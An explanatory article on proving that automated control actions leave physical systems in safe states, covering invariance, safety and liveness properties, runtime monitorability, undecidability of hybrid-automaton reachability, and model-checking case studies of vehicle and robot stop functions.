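# Proving that an automated control action leaves a physical system in a safe state

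## What does it mean for an automated action to end in a safe state?

Automatic controllers brake cars, close valves in chemical works and turn aircraft away from the ground without waiting for a person. Where a wrong movement can hurt someone, engineers want stronger evidence of safety than a run of successful tests, because tests cover only a few of the situations a machine will meet. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe AI for CPS* (cyber-physical systems, machines that combine software with physical motion), consider it infeasible to establish the safety of today's self-driving cars by testing. Proof can provide some of that evidence. Engineers describe the machine with equations, specify exactly which conditions are acceptable, and prove mathematically that every motion the equations allow stays within those conditions or ends in them.

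The value of such a proof depends first on which claim it proves. "The car braked and ended up safe" combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

### A vehicle that must stop

A vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight road, with a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead. Its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. Braking from speed v at a constant deceleration b takes v/b seconds, and the average speed over that time is v/2, so the vehicle covers v²/(2b) metres before it stops. Braking at 5 m/s², it stops after 4 seconds and 400/10 = 40 m, 10 m short of the obstacle.

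The *controller* is the software that triggers braking. The *plant* is whatever the controller acts on, here the vehicle, with its mass and tyres, and the road under it. An *actuator*, such as the brake hydraulics, turns the controller's commands into physical effects. A *sensor*, such as a wheel-speed sensor or a radar, sends measurements back to the controller, so the four parts form a loop.

The *state* of the plant is the set of values that determine what it can do next. For this vehicle, those values are its position and speed. Two identical vehicles with the same position and speed have the same options, regardless of how they got there. A *safe set* is a collection of states that a specification defines as acceptable, and a specification may define more than one. While the vehicle is braking, every state short of the obstacle is acceptable, but once the action is over, the vehicle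 must also be at rest.

### Four facts about one command

Showing that an automated action ended in a safe state involves four separate facts, none of which guarantees the next: the controller issued the command, the actuator responded, the plant reached the intended state, and the plant stays there. A timestamped log entry for a brake command, for example, doesn't prove that the vehicle stopped.

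The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, describes how an aircraft's automatic wheel brakes can fail to slow it on landing even after the brake unit sends its command. A wiring error can keep the command from reaching the actuator, or the command can arrive and the actuator can fail or respond too slowly. (Delay alone can be enough. At 20 m/s, the vehicle in the example travels another 10 m during a half-second delay, which uses up its entire margin.) The brakes can also clamp correctly without slowing the aircraft, because its wheels are hydroplaning on a wet runway. In that last case, logs of the command and the actuator would show no fault.

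A physical system can also act without a command. In another of their scenarios, a hydraulic valve fails and the brakes come on during take-off. So a log with no brake command in it does not show that the brakes stayed off.

People confuse these facts when they read logs, and designers build the same confusion into software. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw in control algorithms, which is to treat earlier commands as having taken effect. They consider it especially relevant when no feedback would show otherwise. The brake unit in their example may then withhold a command that the aircraft needs because it treats braking as already under way. Adding a sensor does not automatically solve the problem, since locked wheels give a reading of zero speed while the aircraft is still sliding.

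The difference between reaching a safe state and staying in it is easy to overlook. In June 2026 Ford was recalling more than 741,000 vehicles in the United States because a transmission problem may damage the park system, as ABC 10 News San Diego's *Ford recalling more than 741,00 vehicles because of park system issue* (2026) reported. Affected vehicles can roll away, according to CBS News' *Ford recalls more than 741,000 vehicles*, though Ford estimated that only 1% of the recalled vehicles have the defect. The driver may have issued the right command and stopped in the right place before the vehicle rolls away.

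### Why being safe now is not enough

If the obstacle is 30 m ahead instead of 50 m and everything else is unchanged, the vehicle is still in the set of states short of the obstacle. Yet even if it brakes as hard as it can from this instant, the square of its speed after 30 m is 400 − 2 × 5 × 30 = 100, so it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, two seconds from now. To stop in time, it would need either a deceleration of about 6.7 m/s², which its brakes cannot supply, or an initial speed of no more than about 17.3 m/s.

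Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works through the same case with a robot approaching a wall. The states free of collision form what Derajić calls the constraint set. Inside it lies a smaller one, the maximal safe set, which holds the states from which some permitted action avoids collision for all future time. For a robot at distance d from the wall, closing at speed v, the condition for belonging to the smaller set is

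d ≥ v²/(2b).

States that satisfy the constraint now but fail this condition are *inevitable collision states*. A vehicle confined to a straight line can avoid a collision only by braking. For a vehicle that can also steer, Derajić counts a collision as inevitable only when neither braking nor steering can prevent it. Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance, so the region of such states grows quickly with speed.

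Of the two sets, only the smaller is forward invariant, which *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) defines to mean that every motion that starts in the set remains in it at all later times. For the braking vehicle, this can be checked by hand. Under full braking, the distance d shrinks at the rate v. The braking distance v²/(2b) also shrinks at the rate v, because the speed falls at the rate b. The difference between the two therefore stays constant until the vehicle stops, whether the vehicle starts with 10 m to spare or 10 m short. This proof covers every starting speed and distance, which no number of test drives could do.

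Derajić's maximal safe set is *controlled* invariant, meaning that from each state in it, some permitted action keeps the system inside. The controller installed in the vehicle may not take that action. If a driver-assistance program brakes at half strength, the vehicle can leave the set from a state where full braking would have kept it inside. A claim about a particular vehicle therefore has to be about the plant and its controller together. From here on, *invariant set* means a set that this combined system cannot leave once inside.

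A constraint set that comes from the requirements is generally not controlled invariant, as *SafeSpace* (2026) notes, so engineers have to look for an invariant set within it. Terminology varies. Derajić reserves "safe set" for sets that are already controlled invariant, and Gacsi and colleagues warn that a user-defined constraint set need not be a safe set in that sense. It is simpler to use "safe" for what a specification defines as safe and "invariant" for a property that follows from the dynamics. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), on a control system for an F-16 test jet, describes invariance as a "powerful proxy for safety". It is only a proxy because an invariant set can consist of undesirable states.

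### Safety closure in three parts

Invariance alone never brings anything to a halt, either. A vehicle that circles an empty test track for ever remains in the set of collision-free states and never completes a stop. A claim about how an action *ends* has to contain more, and a convenient name for the full claim is the *safety closure of an action*. The phrase has no standard definition in this sense (in logic "safety closure" is an established term for something else, the strongest "nothing bad happens" requirement that a property implies, and *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) generalises that notion). As a working definition, an action has safety closure if three conditions hold:

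1. No harm on the way: from the start of the action to its end, the plant never enters a state that the specification counts as harmful.
2. Arrival by a deadline: the plant reaches the safe set no later than a stated time.
3. Staying: once there, the plant does not leave the safe set.

The closest match in the technical literature to ending in a safe state is a property called "reach, avoid and remain". *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023), which describes a software tool that searches for mathematical certificates of such properties, defines it using four sets of states: the initial states, the unsafe states, a goal set, and a final set that contains the goal set and does not overlap the unsafe states. The property holds if, from every initial state, the system avoids the unsafe states up to some finite time T, is in the goal set at T, and stays in the final set from T onwards.

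For the vehicle 50 m from the obstacle, the unsafe states are those in which it has hit the obstacle, and the goal and final sets can both consist of the states in which it is at rest short of the obstacle. T is then 4 seconds. The formula requires only that T be finite, so a vehicle that crept towards the obstacle for ten minutes before stopping would also satisfy it. The working definition therefore adds a deadline, which requires T to be no greater than some stated number, say 5 seconds.

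Leaving out the last clause gives a weaker property, "reach while avoid". Edwards and colleagues state explicitly that this property allows the system to enter the goal set, leave it and then enter the unsafe set. A vehicle that stops on a slope at 4 seconds and rolls into the obstacle at 20 seconds satisfies the property, though few people would call the outcome safe.

The condition of staying also implies that the target contains an invariant set. If a system satisfies what *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (2020) calls a reach-avoid-stay specification, then the states it can occupy after some finite time form such a set. In practice, "for all later times" should mean until someone deliberately begins a new action, such as driving a parked car away.

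### Right in the model, right in the world

The braking vehicle's position and speed change smoothly, following differential equations, while the decision to brake happens at an instant and switches the vehicle from one law of motion to another. A model that combines smooth and instantaneous change is a *hybrid system*.

Fulton and Platzer write one down for almost exactly this vehicle. Their controller repeatedly chooses between accelerating and braking, with at most a fixed reaction time between choices, and it may accelerate only if there will still be room to brake afterwards. Between choices the car moves under its chosen acceleration plus a disturbance that can take any value between two bounds. Allowing for a disturbance of up to D, the condition for being able to stop becomes

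d > v²/(2(b − D)).

A forward push of 1 m/s², such as a moderate downhill slope might give, increases the stopping distance from 40 m to 50 m, so the vehicle that had 10 m to spare no longer meets the condition. The specified property is that the car stays short of the obstacle in every state the model can reach. This covers only the working definition's requirement that no harm occurs on the way. Arrival by a deadline would need a separate proof.

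*Verification* means showing that a controller meets its specification within a model, and *validation* means checking that the model and the specification are themselves right. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version of the distinction: "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. Checking the arithmetic that produced 40 m is verification, while checking the 5 m/s² used in it is validation. If a wet road allows only 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 80 m to stop and hits an obstacle 50 m away at about 12 m/s, even though the derivation was correct. Luckcuck calls the difference between a design-time model of the surroundings and the real world the "reality gap".

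A model can contain a wrong number, or it can omit a quantity that matters. Gacsi and colleagues study braking when the wheels on one side have good grip and those on the other are on ice. Full braking on both sides twists the vehicle and may spin it, while braking both sides with equal force keeps it straight but lengthens the stop. If the modeled state includes only position and speed along a line, even a rigorous proof about it cannot rule out a spin, because the state omits rotation.

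The specification can also be wrong. Defining "safe" as "stopped", for example, is not enough, because a robot may stop in a hazardous place. *Safe-ROS* (2025) makes this point about a robot that a verified component supervises.

*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes how a missing software requirement helped destroy the Mars Polar Lander. The lander extended its legs during descent, as planned. Sensors in the footpads detected the resulting vibration, which was within specification, and sent the computer a momentary signal, as required. The computer then shut off the descent engines, as specified, and the lander fell, hitting the surface at 80 km/h. The software lacked a requirement to keep the engines running unless a landing indication was active. According to Thomas, the safety assessment missed this omission because it relied on methods that look for failures, and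 every part involved had behaved as specified.

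## Which claims about a final state can be proven or refuted at all?

Even with a correct model and a complete specification, the wording of a claim limits what anyone can establish about it. Suppose an engineer claims that a braking vehicle will eventually stop, and an hour later it is still rolling. This does not refute the claim, because the vehicle could stop in the next minute. If the engineer had claimed that it would stop within 5 seconds, we would have known after 5 seconds whether the claim was true.

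### Safety and liveness

Logicians treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run ends. A *property* is a set of runs, and a system has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) used this model to give precise definitions of two kinds of property that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport had described informally.

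A *safety property* requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, every run that violates it begins with a finite segment, and every continuation of that segment also violates the property. "The vehicle never hits the obstacle" is a safety property, since nothing that happens after a collision can undo it.

A *liveness property* requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. Formally, every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. "The vehicle eventually stops" is a liveness property because a stop can follow any amount of rolling. The continuation can be any sequence of states, even one that a real vehicle could not produce.

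Many useful requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, "the vehicle eventually stops, and does not hit the obstacle before then" combines a safety property (no collision before the stop) with a liveness property (a stop). A collision before the stop violates it at a definite moment, but a vehicle that rolls forever without a collision violates it at no particular moment. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

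### The safety closure of "eventually stopped"

The safety half of this decomposition is the *safety closure* of the property P, the smallest safety property that contains P. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) defines it as the set of runs whose finite beginnings are each also the beginning of some run in P.

The liveness half of the decomposition consists of P together with all runs outside the closure. A run in both halves must be in P, because every other run in the liveness half lies outside the closure. The liveness half is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be continued to a run in it. If the beginning can be continued to a run in P, that run is in the liveness half. Otherwise, every continuation lies outside the closure and is therefore in the liveness half.

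Now let P be "eventually stopped", and consider a vehicle that never stops. Every finite beginning of its run is also the beginning of a run that stops later, so its run belongs to the closure of P, as does every other run. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Safety_Closure*, a collection of computer-checked proofs about closures, includes the corresponding lemma for "eventually terminated".

Monitors are programs that compare a running system with a specification. *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) proves that an ideal monitor for a property and an ideal monitor for its safety closure report a violation on exactly the same observations. Since the closure of "eventually stopped" allows every run, a monitor built from it never raises an alarm, however long the vehicle rolls. A better monitor would not help, because no finite observation violates the original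 claim. If the requirement also forbids a collision before the stop, its closure keeps that part but drops the requirement to stop, so the monitor would report a crash but would raise no alarm if the vehicle circled forever without crashing.

Adding a deadline changes this. If the vehicle moves throughout the first 5 seconds, no continuation can make "stopped within 5 seconds" true. The claim is now a safety property, so it equals its own closure.

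That reasoning relies on the clock reaching 5 seconds. In a mathematical model it might never do so, because a run could consist of ever shorter steps at 4, 4.5, 4.75 seconds and so on. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) excludes such runs from its results on monitoring by requiring time to diverge, meaning that it grows without limit. Real time does diverge, but a monitor whose clock freezes at 4.9 seconds will never report the missed deadline.

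A monitor with a working clock can use the absence of an event as evidence. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a specification that requires an event *a* within the first 10 time units and no event *b* within the first 20. Suppose *a* occurs at time 3 and an irrelevant event occurs at time 7. The monitor cannot give a verdict at time 7, but if nothing further has happened by time 22, it can report that the specification holds. Similarly, a monitor can detect a missed stopping deadline without receiving a message that braking failed, provided it would have received a message that braking succeeded.

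### Which parts of a safe ending can an observer confirm?

The working definition of a safe ending has three parts: no harm occurs on the way, the vehicle reaches a safe state by a deadline, and it stays there. For now, we assume that an observer can see the vehicle's true position and speed, although real sensors only estimate them.

A collision immediately refutes the claim that the vehicle will not collide. Because the action must end by a stated deadline, a complete record without a collision confirms the claim. An observer can also settle whether the vehicle comes to rest in time by checking whether it has stopped by the deadline.

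The claim that a vehicle stays at rest is different, because seeing it roll away refutes the claim but no length of time at rest confirms it. A recalled Ford with a damaged park system could have stood still all night despite the defect. Observation can confirm the weaker claim that the vehicle stood still for ten minutes, and a specification may require only that.

Together, the three parts therefore form a claim that observation can refute but never confirm. In logic, this is a safety property, as long as it includes the deadline. Without the deadline, it would include the claim that the vehicle "eventually comes to rest for good", which finite observation can neither refute nor confirm. It can't be refuted because the vehicle could always come to rest later. Manolios and Trefler work through a property of the same form, that some symbol occurs only finitely often, and its closure is again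 the set of all runs. It can't be confirmed because the vehicle could always start moving again.

| Claim | Can a finite observation refute it? | Can a finite observation confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle never hits the obstacle | Yes | No |
| It eventually stops | No | Yes |
| It stops within 5 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Once stopped, it stays at rest | Yes | No |
| It eventually comes to rest for good | No | No |

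An engineer can often tell from a formula whether a monitor can confirm or refute it. Amara and colleagues give a rule for Metric Temporal Logic, a standard language for timed requirements whose basic operator is "until", with or without a time limit. "Eventually stopped" is an until formula, and "always at rest" is a negated one, since it means that the vehicle does not eventually move. If every until without a time limit is under an even number of negations (including zero), a monitor can confirm the formula whenever it is true. If every such until is under an odd number, a monitor can refute the formula whenever it is false. "Stops within 5 seconds" has no until without a time limit, so both guarantees apply. "Eventually comes to rest for good" has one under an even number of negations and one under an odd number, so the rule gives neither guarantee.

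Proving that the vehicle stays at rest therefore requires an argument from a model. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety properties rely on *invariance*. If the brakes can hold against more force than the slope exerts, a vehicle at rest remains at rest, and this one fact covers all later times. Proofs of liveness properties need a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever. The speed of the braking vehicle is such a quantity, because it drops by 5 m/s every second and cannot go below zero.

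### Monitorability and assumptions

A monitor gives a conclusive verdict only when every continuation of what it has observed would lead to the same answer. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that such a verdict is permanent. Before it can give one, the monitor reports "inconclusive". For some properties, it can reach a point where no further observation would lead to a verdict, and what it has observed by then is known as an "ugly" prefix.

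*Monitorability* concerns whether a monitor can reach a verdict on a property from a finite observation, and its definition varies. Amara and colleagues require a monitor that detects either every violation or every satisfaction of the property. Grosen and colleagues call a property strongly monitorable if every observation has some continuation that leads to a verdict, and weakly monitorable if at least one observation does. "Every request to brake is eventually followed by a stop" meets none of these definitions, because after any finite history the vehicle could still stop for all remaining requests or for none of them.

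Before building a monitor, engineers would like to know whether it could ever prove or refute a given claim. Grosen and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide this for requirements written as deterministic timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks and at most one applicable move for each event. It can also compute how much time must pass before a verdict is possible. No such algorithm exists for a common nondeterministic version of these automata.

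So far, any sequence of states has counted as a possible continuation, but engineers usually know enough about their machine to rule some out. In *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, Henzinger and Saraç consider the requirement that an acknowledgement follow every request, which is unmonitorable for the reason just given. They assume that if a second request arrives before the first is acknowledged, no acknowledgement will ever come. Under this assumption, observing two requests with no acknowledgement between them refutes the requirement.

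The same approach works for the braking vehicle. If we assume that brakes that have not stopped the vehicle after 10 seconds have overheated and never will stop it, then a vehicle still rolling at that point refutes "eventually stops". If we assume instead that a parking lock, once engaged, always holds, then an observer who sees the vehicle at rest with the lock engaged can confirm that it will stay there. That conclusion depends on the assumption about the lock, which may be false for the vehicles in the Ford recall.

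Henzinger and Saraç show that every property becomes a safety property under some assumption. The hard part is justifying that assumption, which is an engineering task. Adding an assumption can also make a monitorable property unmonitorable. For example, "the vehicle never hits the obstacle, and eventually comes to rest for good" is monitorable in the sense of Grosen and colleagues, because a collision could refute it at any moment. Assuming that collisions cannot happen removes that possibility and makes the property unmonitorable. "Monitorable" in this sense means only that a verdict is possible, so even without the assumption, the monitor would never give a verdict on a vehicle that never collides.

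### No algorithm decides every model

An invariance argument has to show that no run of the model leaves the safe set. For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can decide whether this is true.

The standard formalism is the *hybrid automaton*, which has finitely many modes, such as "cruising" and "braking", a law in each mode for how the variables change, and conditions for jumping between modes. The *reachability problem* asks whether some run gets from the initial states to a given target. If the target is the set of collision states, a "no" answer proves safety. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, proved that no algorithm solves this problem, even when every variable is an ordinary clock except one stopwatch, a clock that some modes can pause.

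The proof turns two-counter machines into automata. A two-counter machine is a minimal computer with a finite program and two whole-number counters, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts. The proof stores each counter in a clock. In a version with rates 2 and 1, the clock value 2 stands for zero, 1 stands for one, 0.5 for two, and in general 2 × (1/2)^u stands for the number u. Adding one to the counter halves the clock value. The clock can represent arbitrarily large numbers without exceeding 2, because its value can always be halved again. The automaton reaches a particular mode exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm for reachability would also decide halting.

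The theorem shows that no single procedure can answer correctly for every automaton, but a particular system can still be proven safe, as the hand calculation for the braking vehicle showed. There is also a general but one-sided method for *rectangular* automata, in which each variable's rate of change lies within a fixed interval in each mode. A program computes the states reachable in one step, then two, then three, and so on. If a collision is possible, the program will find it. If not, it may run forever without confirming that the design is safe.

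### What the ways around it give up

One response is to restrict the models. Henzinger and colleagues give an algorithm that always reaches an answer for rectangular automata that meet two further conditions. The automaton must never compare two variables that change at different rates, and whenever a variable's rate changes, the variable must be assigned a new value. The second condition excludes many ordinary physical systems. A water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 cm per second with the valve in one position, and rises by 1 to 3 cm per second in the other, is rectangular, but it violates this condition because its level does not jump when the valve moves. A moving vehicle violates it too, because its position does not jump when its speed changes.

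Another reply is *over-approximation*, which replaces the model with a simpler one that allows every original run and some extra ones. The braking vehicle is not rectangular, because its position changes at a rate equal to its speed, which varies. A simpler model can divide the 4 seconds of braking into four one-second bands, with the speed between 15 and 20 m/s in the first, between 10 and 15 m/s in the second, and so on. It requires only that the position advance at some rate within the current band. The vehicle then travels between 30 and 50 m, and since the obstacle is 50 m away, contact cannot be ruled out. With eight half-second bands, the range shrinks to between 35 and 45 m, which proves that the vehicle stops before the obstacle.

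If the simpler model is safe, so is the original. But a reported collision may come from one of the extra runs, as it did with four bands, so a user cannot tell from the report alone whether to fix the design or refine the model.

A time limit also helps. In *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time*, Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2011) proved that an algorithm can decide whether a rectangular automaton reaches a target within a fixed time if no variable ever decreases. The banded vehicle meets this condition because its position and clock only increase. A time limit does not limit the number of mode changes, but their proof shows that if any run reaches the target in time, a run with a limited number of changes does too.

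*Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) shows that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the model. The problem becomes undecidable again if variables may both rise and fall, as the position of a reversing vehicle does, or if the model compares two variables, such as the positions of two cars. A time-bounded analysis also doesn't cover what happens after the time limit, so an analysis of the first 5 seconds can prove that the vehicle arrives without harm, but not that it stays where it stopped.

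The last approach gives up exactness. The counter encoding relies on telling apart clock values that are arbitrarily close together, which no physical device can do. In *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) let the user choose any positive tolerance δ, however small. Their algorithm then determines either that a mathematical claim is true or that a version of it made stricter by δ is false.

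One example is the claim that the vehicle stops with more than 0 m to spare. A tolerance of 0.5 m gives a stricter claim, that it stops with more than 0.5 m to spare. If the obstacle is 50 m away, the vehicle stops with 10 m to spare, and the algorithm must return "true". If the obstacle is 39 m away, the vehicle hits it, and the algorithm must report that the stricter claim is false. At 40.3 m, the vehicle stops with 0.3 m to spare, so the original claim is true and the stricter claim is false, and the algorithm may return either answer. The method also requires every variable, including time, to range over a bounded interval. Gao, Avigad and Clarke show that the general problem stays undecidable if either the tolerance or the bounds are missing.

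In *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) apply the idea to hybrid automata, with limits on the time and the number of mode changes. Their tool, dReach, returns "safe" or "δ-unsafe", which means that some change of at most δ to the model would make it unsafe. They argue that engineers should treat a δ-unsafe system as unsafe because real systems cannot avoid small disturbances. This is persuasive when δ is about the size of the real disturbances, but δ loosens the formulas that describe the model, and a given value does not translate directly into a physical disturbance such as a gust of wind or a slope. They also acknowledge that not every way of adding noise helps, since earlier work with a slightly different definition found no theoretical gain.

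Within those limits, the answer "safe" is exact for the model, but it does not guarantee a margin. In the grey area, the tool may return "safe" for a vehicle that stops 0.3 m before the obstacle. Anyone who needs a margin has to include it in the claim, for instance "the vehicle always stops at least 1 m before the obstacle".

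## How do model checking and reachability analysis find where a system can end up?

The software that decides when a vehicle should brake has a finite number of possible states, and a computer can often check all of them. Engineers call this exhaustive search *model checking*. But the vehicle's speed and position can take infinitely many values, so a program has to track whole ranges of values at once. This is a form of *reachability analysis*. Its result is the *reachable set*, which contains every state the model can reach from given starting states.

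### Checking a supervisor with three modes

A supervisor is the top-level part of a controller, which decides what the other parts should be doing. Suppose a vehicle's supervisor has three modes: drive, stopping and stopped. A fault signal can switch on or off at any step, and to keep the model finite, speed has only the levels 2, 1 and 0. The rules are:

- In drive, the speed is 2. If the fault signal is on, the next mode is stopping, still at speed 2.
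- In stopping, the speed falls by one level per step. Once it is 0, the next mode is stopped.
- In stopped, the speed stays at 0 and the mode never changes.

A state of this model is a combination of mode, speed and fault signal, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The checker starts from drive at speed 2 with no fault and lists the two states that can come next, one with the fault signal on and one with it off. It then lists the successors of each new state, and repeats this until it finds no new states. The search ends with ten states. The other eight combinations, such as "stopped at speed 2", can never occur, which proves that the supervisor never reports a stop while the vehicle is moving.

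Other claims are about whole runs. In *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds the operators "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, an engineer can write "always, if the fault signal is on, then eventually the mode is stopped". A system with finitely many states must revisit some of them in an endless run. So if any run violates the claim, there is a violating run that ends by repeating a loop forever, and the checker can search for a loop that follows a fault and never passes through stopped. The rules above allow no such loop, because a fault during driving always leads to stopped four steps later.

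Suppose that, for convenience, a designer makes the supervisor return to drive at speed 2 if the fault signal clears during stopping. The model can still reach exactly the same ten states, so the check on individual states still passes. But the search for loops finds one that alternates between drive with the signal on and stopping with the signal off. This path is a *counterexample*, and it shows the designer that a flickering fault signal can keep the vehicle driving indefinitely. No finite observation could refute "eventually stopped", but a model checker can refute it for the model because the rules allow the loop to repeat forever.

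### A safe-stop supervisor for a research vehicle

In *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (2019), Krook, Svensson and colleagues applied this method to an electric research vehicle at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The vehicle had to drive itself from one parking lot to another by road. Separate planners found paths through the lots and along the road, and the supervisor decided which path the vehicle followed.

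If the GPS sensor failed or a planner found no path, the supervisor activated a safe-stop planner. This planner had a library of precomputed stopping trajectories. It discarded those that would cause a collision and chose the one with the best score, which favoured stopping outside the traffic lanes. The aim was a *minimal risk condition*, the stable state, usually a stop, that an automated vehicle must reach when it cannot continue. If the safe-stop planner also failed, the supervisor applied the emergency brake. Krook and colleagues acknowledge that emergency braking does not generally end in a minimal risk condition, but they consider it safer than driving on with a critical failure.

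The vehicle had to meet seven requirements, written in linear temporal logic (LTL). The broadest was that every run either keeps returning to the goal state, mission after mission, or eventually stays permanently in a safe stop or an emergency stop. Other requirements were that from any point in a run the speed eventually reaches zero, that the vehicle never drives past the end of a path unless the next path is known, and that it makes a safe stop only after an error.

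The model checker SPIN confirmed all seven requirements in a total of 247 seconds. The broadest took 136 seconds and 127 million transitions. Krook and colleagues also gave SPIN a claim that should be false, that the vehicle never reaches its goal, and SPIN found a counterexample in 0.6 seconds. This check was useful because several of the requirements have the form "if the vehicle stops here, then an error has occurred", and a faulty model in which the vehicle never leaves the parking lot would satisfy all of those.

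The proof is much weaker on physical stopping. To prove that the speed is always eventually zero, Krook and colleagues assumed that the ordinary planner can always stop the vehicle at the end of a path, that the safe-stop planner can stop it unless that planner has failed, and that the emergency brake can always stop it. The model checker therefore showed that the supervisor always requests a stop when it should, but the proof assumed that the vehicle then stops. The requirement set no deadline for stopping. The proof also excluded the safe-stop planner, which was responsible for avoiding other road users, and hazard detection and actuator failures were left to future research.

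The proof also depends on the researchers having correctly translated a diagram of the supervisor into SPIN's input language by hand. A program generated the vehicle's C++ code from the same diagram, so a mistake in the translation could have produced a proof about a slightly different supervisor from the one on the vehicle. To reduce this risk, they suggest running the same scenario in the SPIN model, in simulators and on the vehicle, and comparing the sequences of states. In their scenario, they injected a GPS failure during the drive, and the vehicle stopped outside the active lanes in simulation and beside the road in a real-world test.

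Even translating a requirement from English into logic can lose part of its meaning. One requirement was that any error must lead to a stop, but its formula mentions only sensor failures. In this case the broadest requirement covers the omission, because a vehicle stuck after a planning failure would violate it. Noticing this takes some care. Krook (2022) writes in *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, that the difficulty of anticipating how several requirements interact is an obstacle to using such methods.

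### A stop function for a nuclear inspection robot

A model checker can also explore a program's executions directly, so no one has to translate the program's logic by hand. *Safe-ROS*, published in November 2025, does this for a small four-wheeled robot intended for routine inspections at a UK nuclear site. Unverified navigation software plans the robot's route. A separate stop function monitors the distances measured by a laser scanner. Its one requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

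The researchers wrote the stop function as an *agent*, a program that stores "beliefs" and has plans that respond to them. This agent's only plan is to send a stop command and record the belief "stopped" when the belief "too close" appears. A model checker called AJPF explored the program's possible executions and confirmed that whenever the agent holds the belief "too close", it eventually holds the belief "stopped". AJPF cannot express deadlines, so the researchers replaced "immediately" in the requirement with "eventually" in the formula.

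This result is narrow because the agent records "stopped" straight after sending the command, so the property would hold even if the motors were disconnected. The check may also have a gap. The published extract of the test environment generates the observation "stopped" at random, but contains nothing that generates "too close". If the full environment doesn't generate it either, the formula is true only because its condition never arises. Checking a deliberately false claim like the one Krook and colleagues used, in this case "the agent never believes it is too close", would show whether the condition ever arises.

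A second proof covers the program that passes speed commands to the wheels. The researchers modelled it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the program sends a speed of zero when a stop has been requested and otherwise forwards commands unchanged. In the deployed system, the program resumes forwarding commands once the stop signals end, so neither proof shows that the robot stays at rest.

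They then tested the robot on a mission with three inspection points. In a simulated waste store, the stop function intervened so often that they had to adjust the route planner, and the stop function still intervened several times afterwards. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, they moved obstacles before and during the mission, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. They do not report the number of trials or the stopping distances.

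With a threshold of 5 cm, a robot that travels at 0.4 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² has room to stop, because it needs 4 cm. But if a tenth of a second passes between the laser reading and the braking, the robot travels another 4 cm and hits the obstacle, even though the agent has behaved exactly as proved.

### Searching within bounds

The number of states multiplies with every variable, so an exhaustive search soon takes too much computation. *Bounded model checking* examines only runs of up to a chosen number of steps, k. As *Finding Security Vulnerabilities in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Using Software Verification* (2019) explains, a program unfolds the system k times into one formula, which can be satisfied exactly when a counterexample of at most k steps exists. A constraint solver then searches for values that satisfy the formula. Many of these solvers are *SMT solvers*, which combine logic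 with arithmetic.

For the three-mode supervisor, the unknowns are the mode, speed and fault signal at each step. The constraints are the starting state, the rules, and the negation of the claim being tested. One such claim is that the supervisor reaches the stopped mode within four steps of a fault. The version with the flickering-signal defect violates this claim, but the shortest counterexample takes five steps, one for the fault to appear and four more without a stop. The solver therefore finds no solution with k = 4, even though the design is defective, and finds the counterexample with k = 5.

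*Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to check missions flown by a single drone. The model covers the stages of the mission, step-by-step movement in three dimensions, battery use, obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits. It also has an emergency state, which represents the loss of any safe way to recover. The positions of obstacles and no-fly zones are unknowns, and the solver looks for any permitted map, together with a flight through it, that violates the mission's requirements. Ordinary bounded checking would examine one fixed map.

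If the solver finds a solution, the engineer gets a specific map and flight path to study. If it proves that none exists, the mission policy is correct for every map within the bounds. Ten thousand simulated flights could not establish that, because they might not include a dangerous arrangement of obstacles. But the guarantee does not cover maps with more obstacles than the model permits, or longer flights. It is also subject to every simplification in the model. For example, if a model moves a drone 5 m per step and checks its position only at the end of each step, the drone can pass through a thin wall without the check detecting a collision.

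### Following a range of speeds and positions

For continuous motion, a reachability tool starts with a set of states and calculates which states the system could be in a short time later. It uses an approximate formula, enlarges the resulting set to cover the formula's greatest possible error, and checks whether the enlarged set overlaps the unsafe set. If it doesn't, the tool repeats the calculation from the enlarged set.

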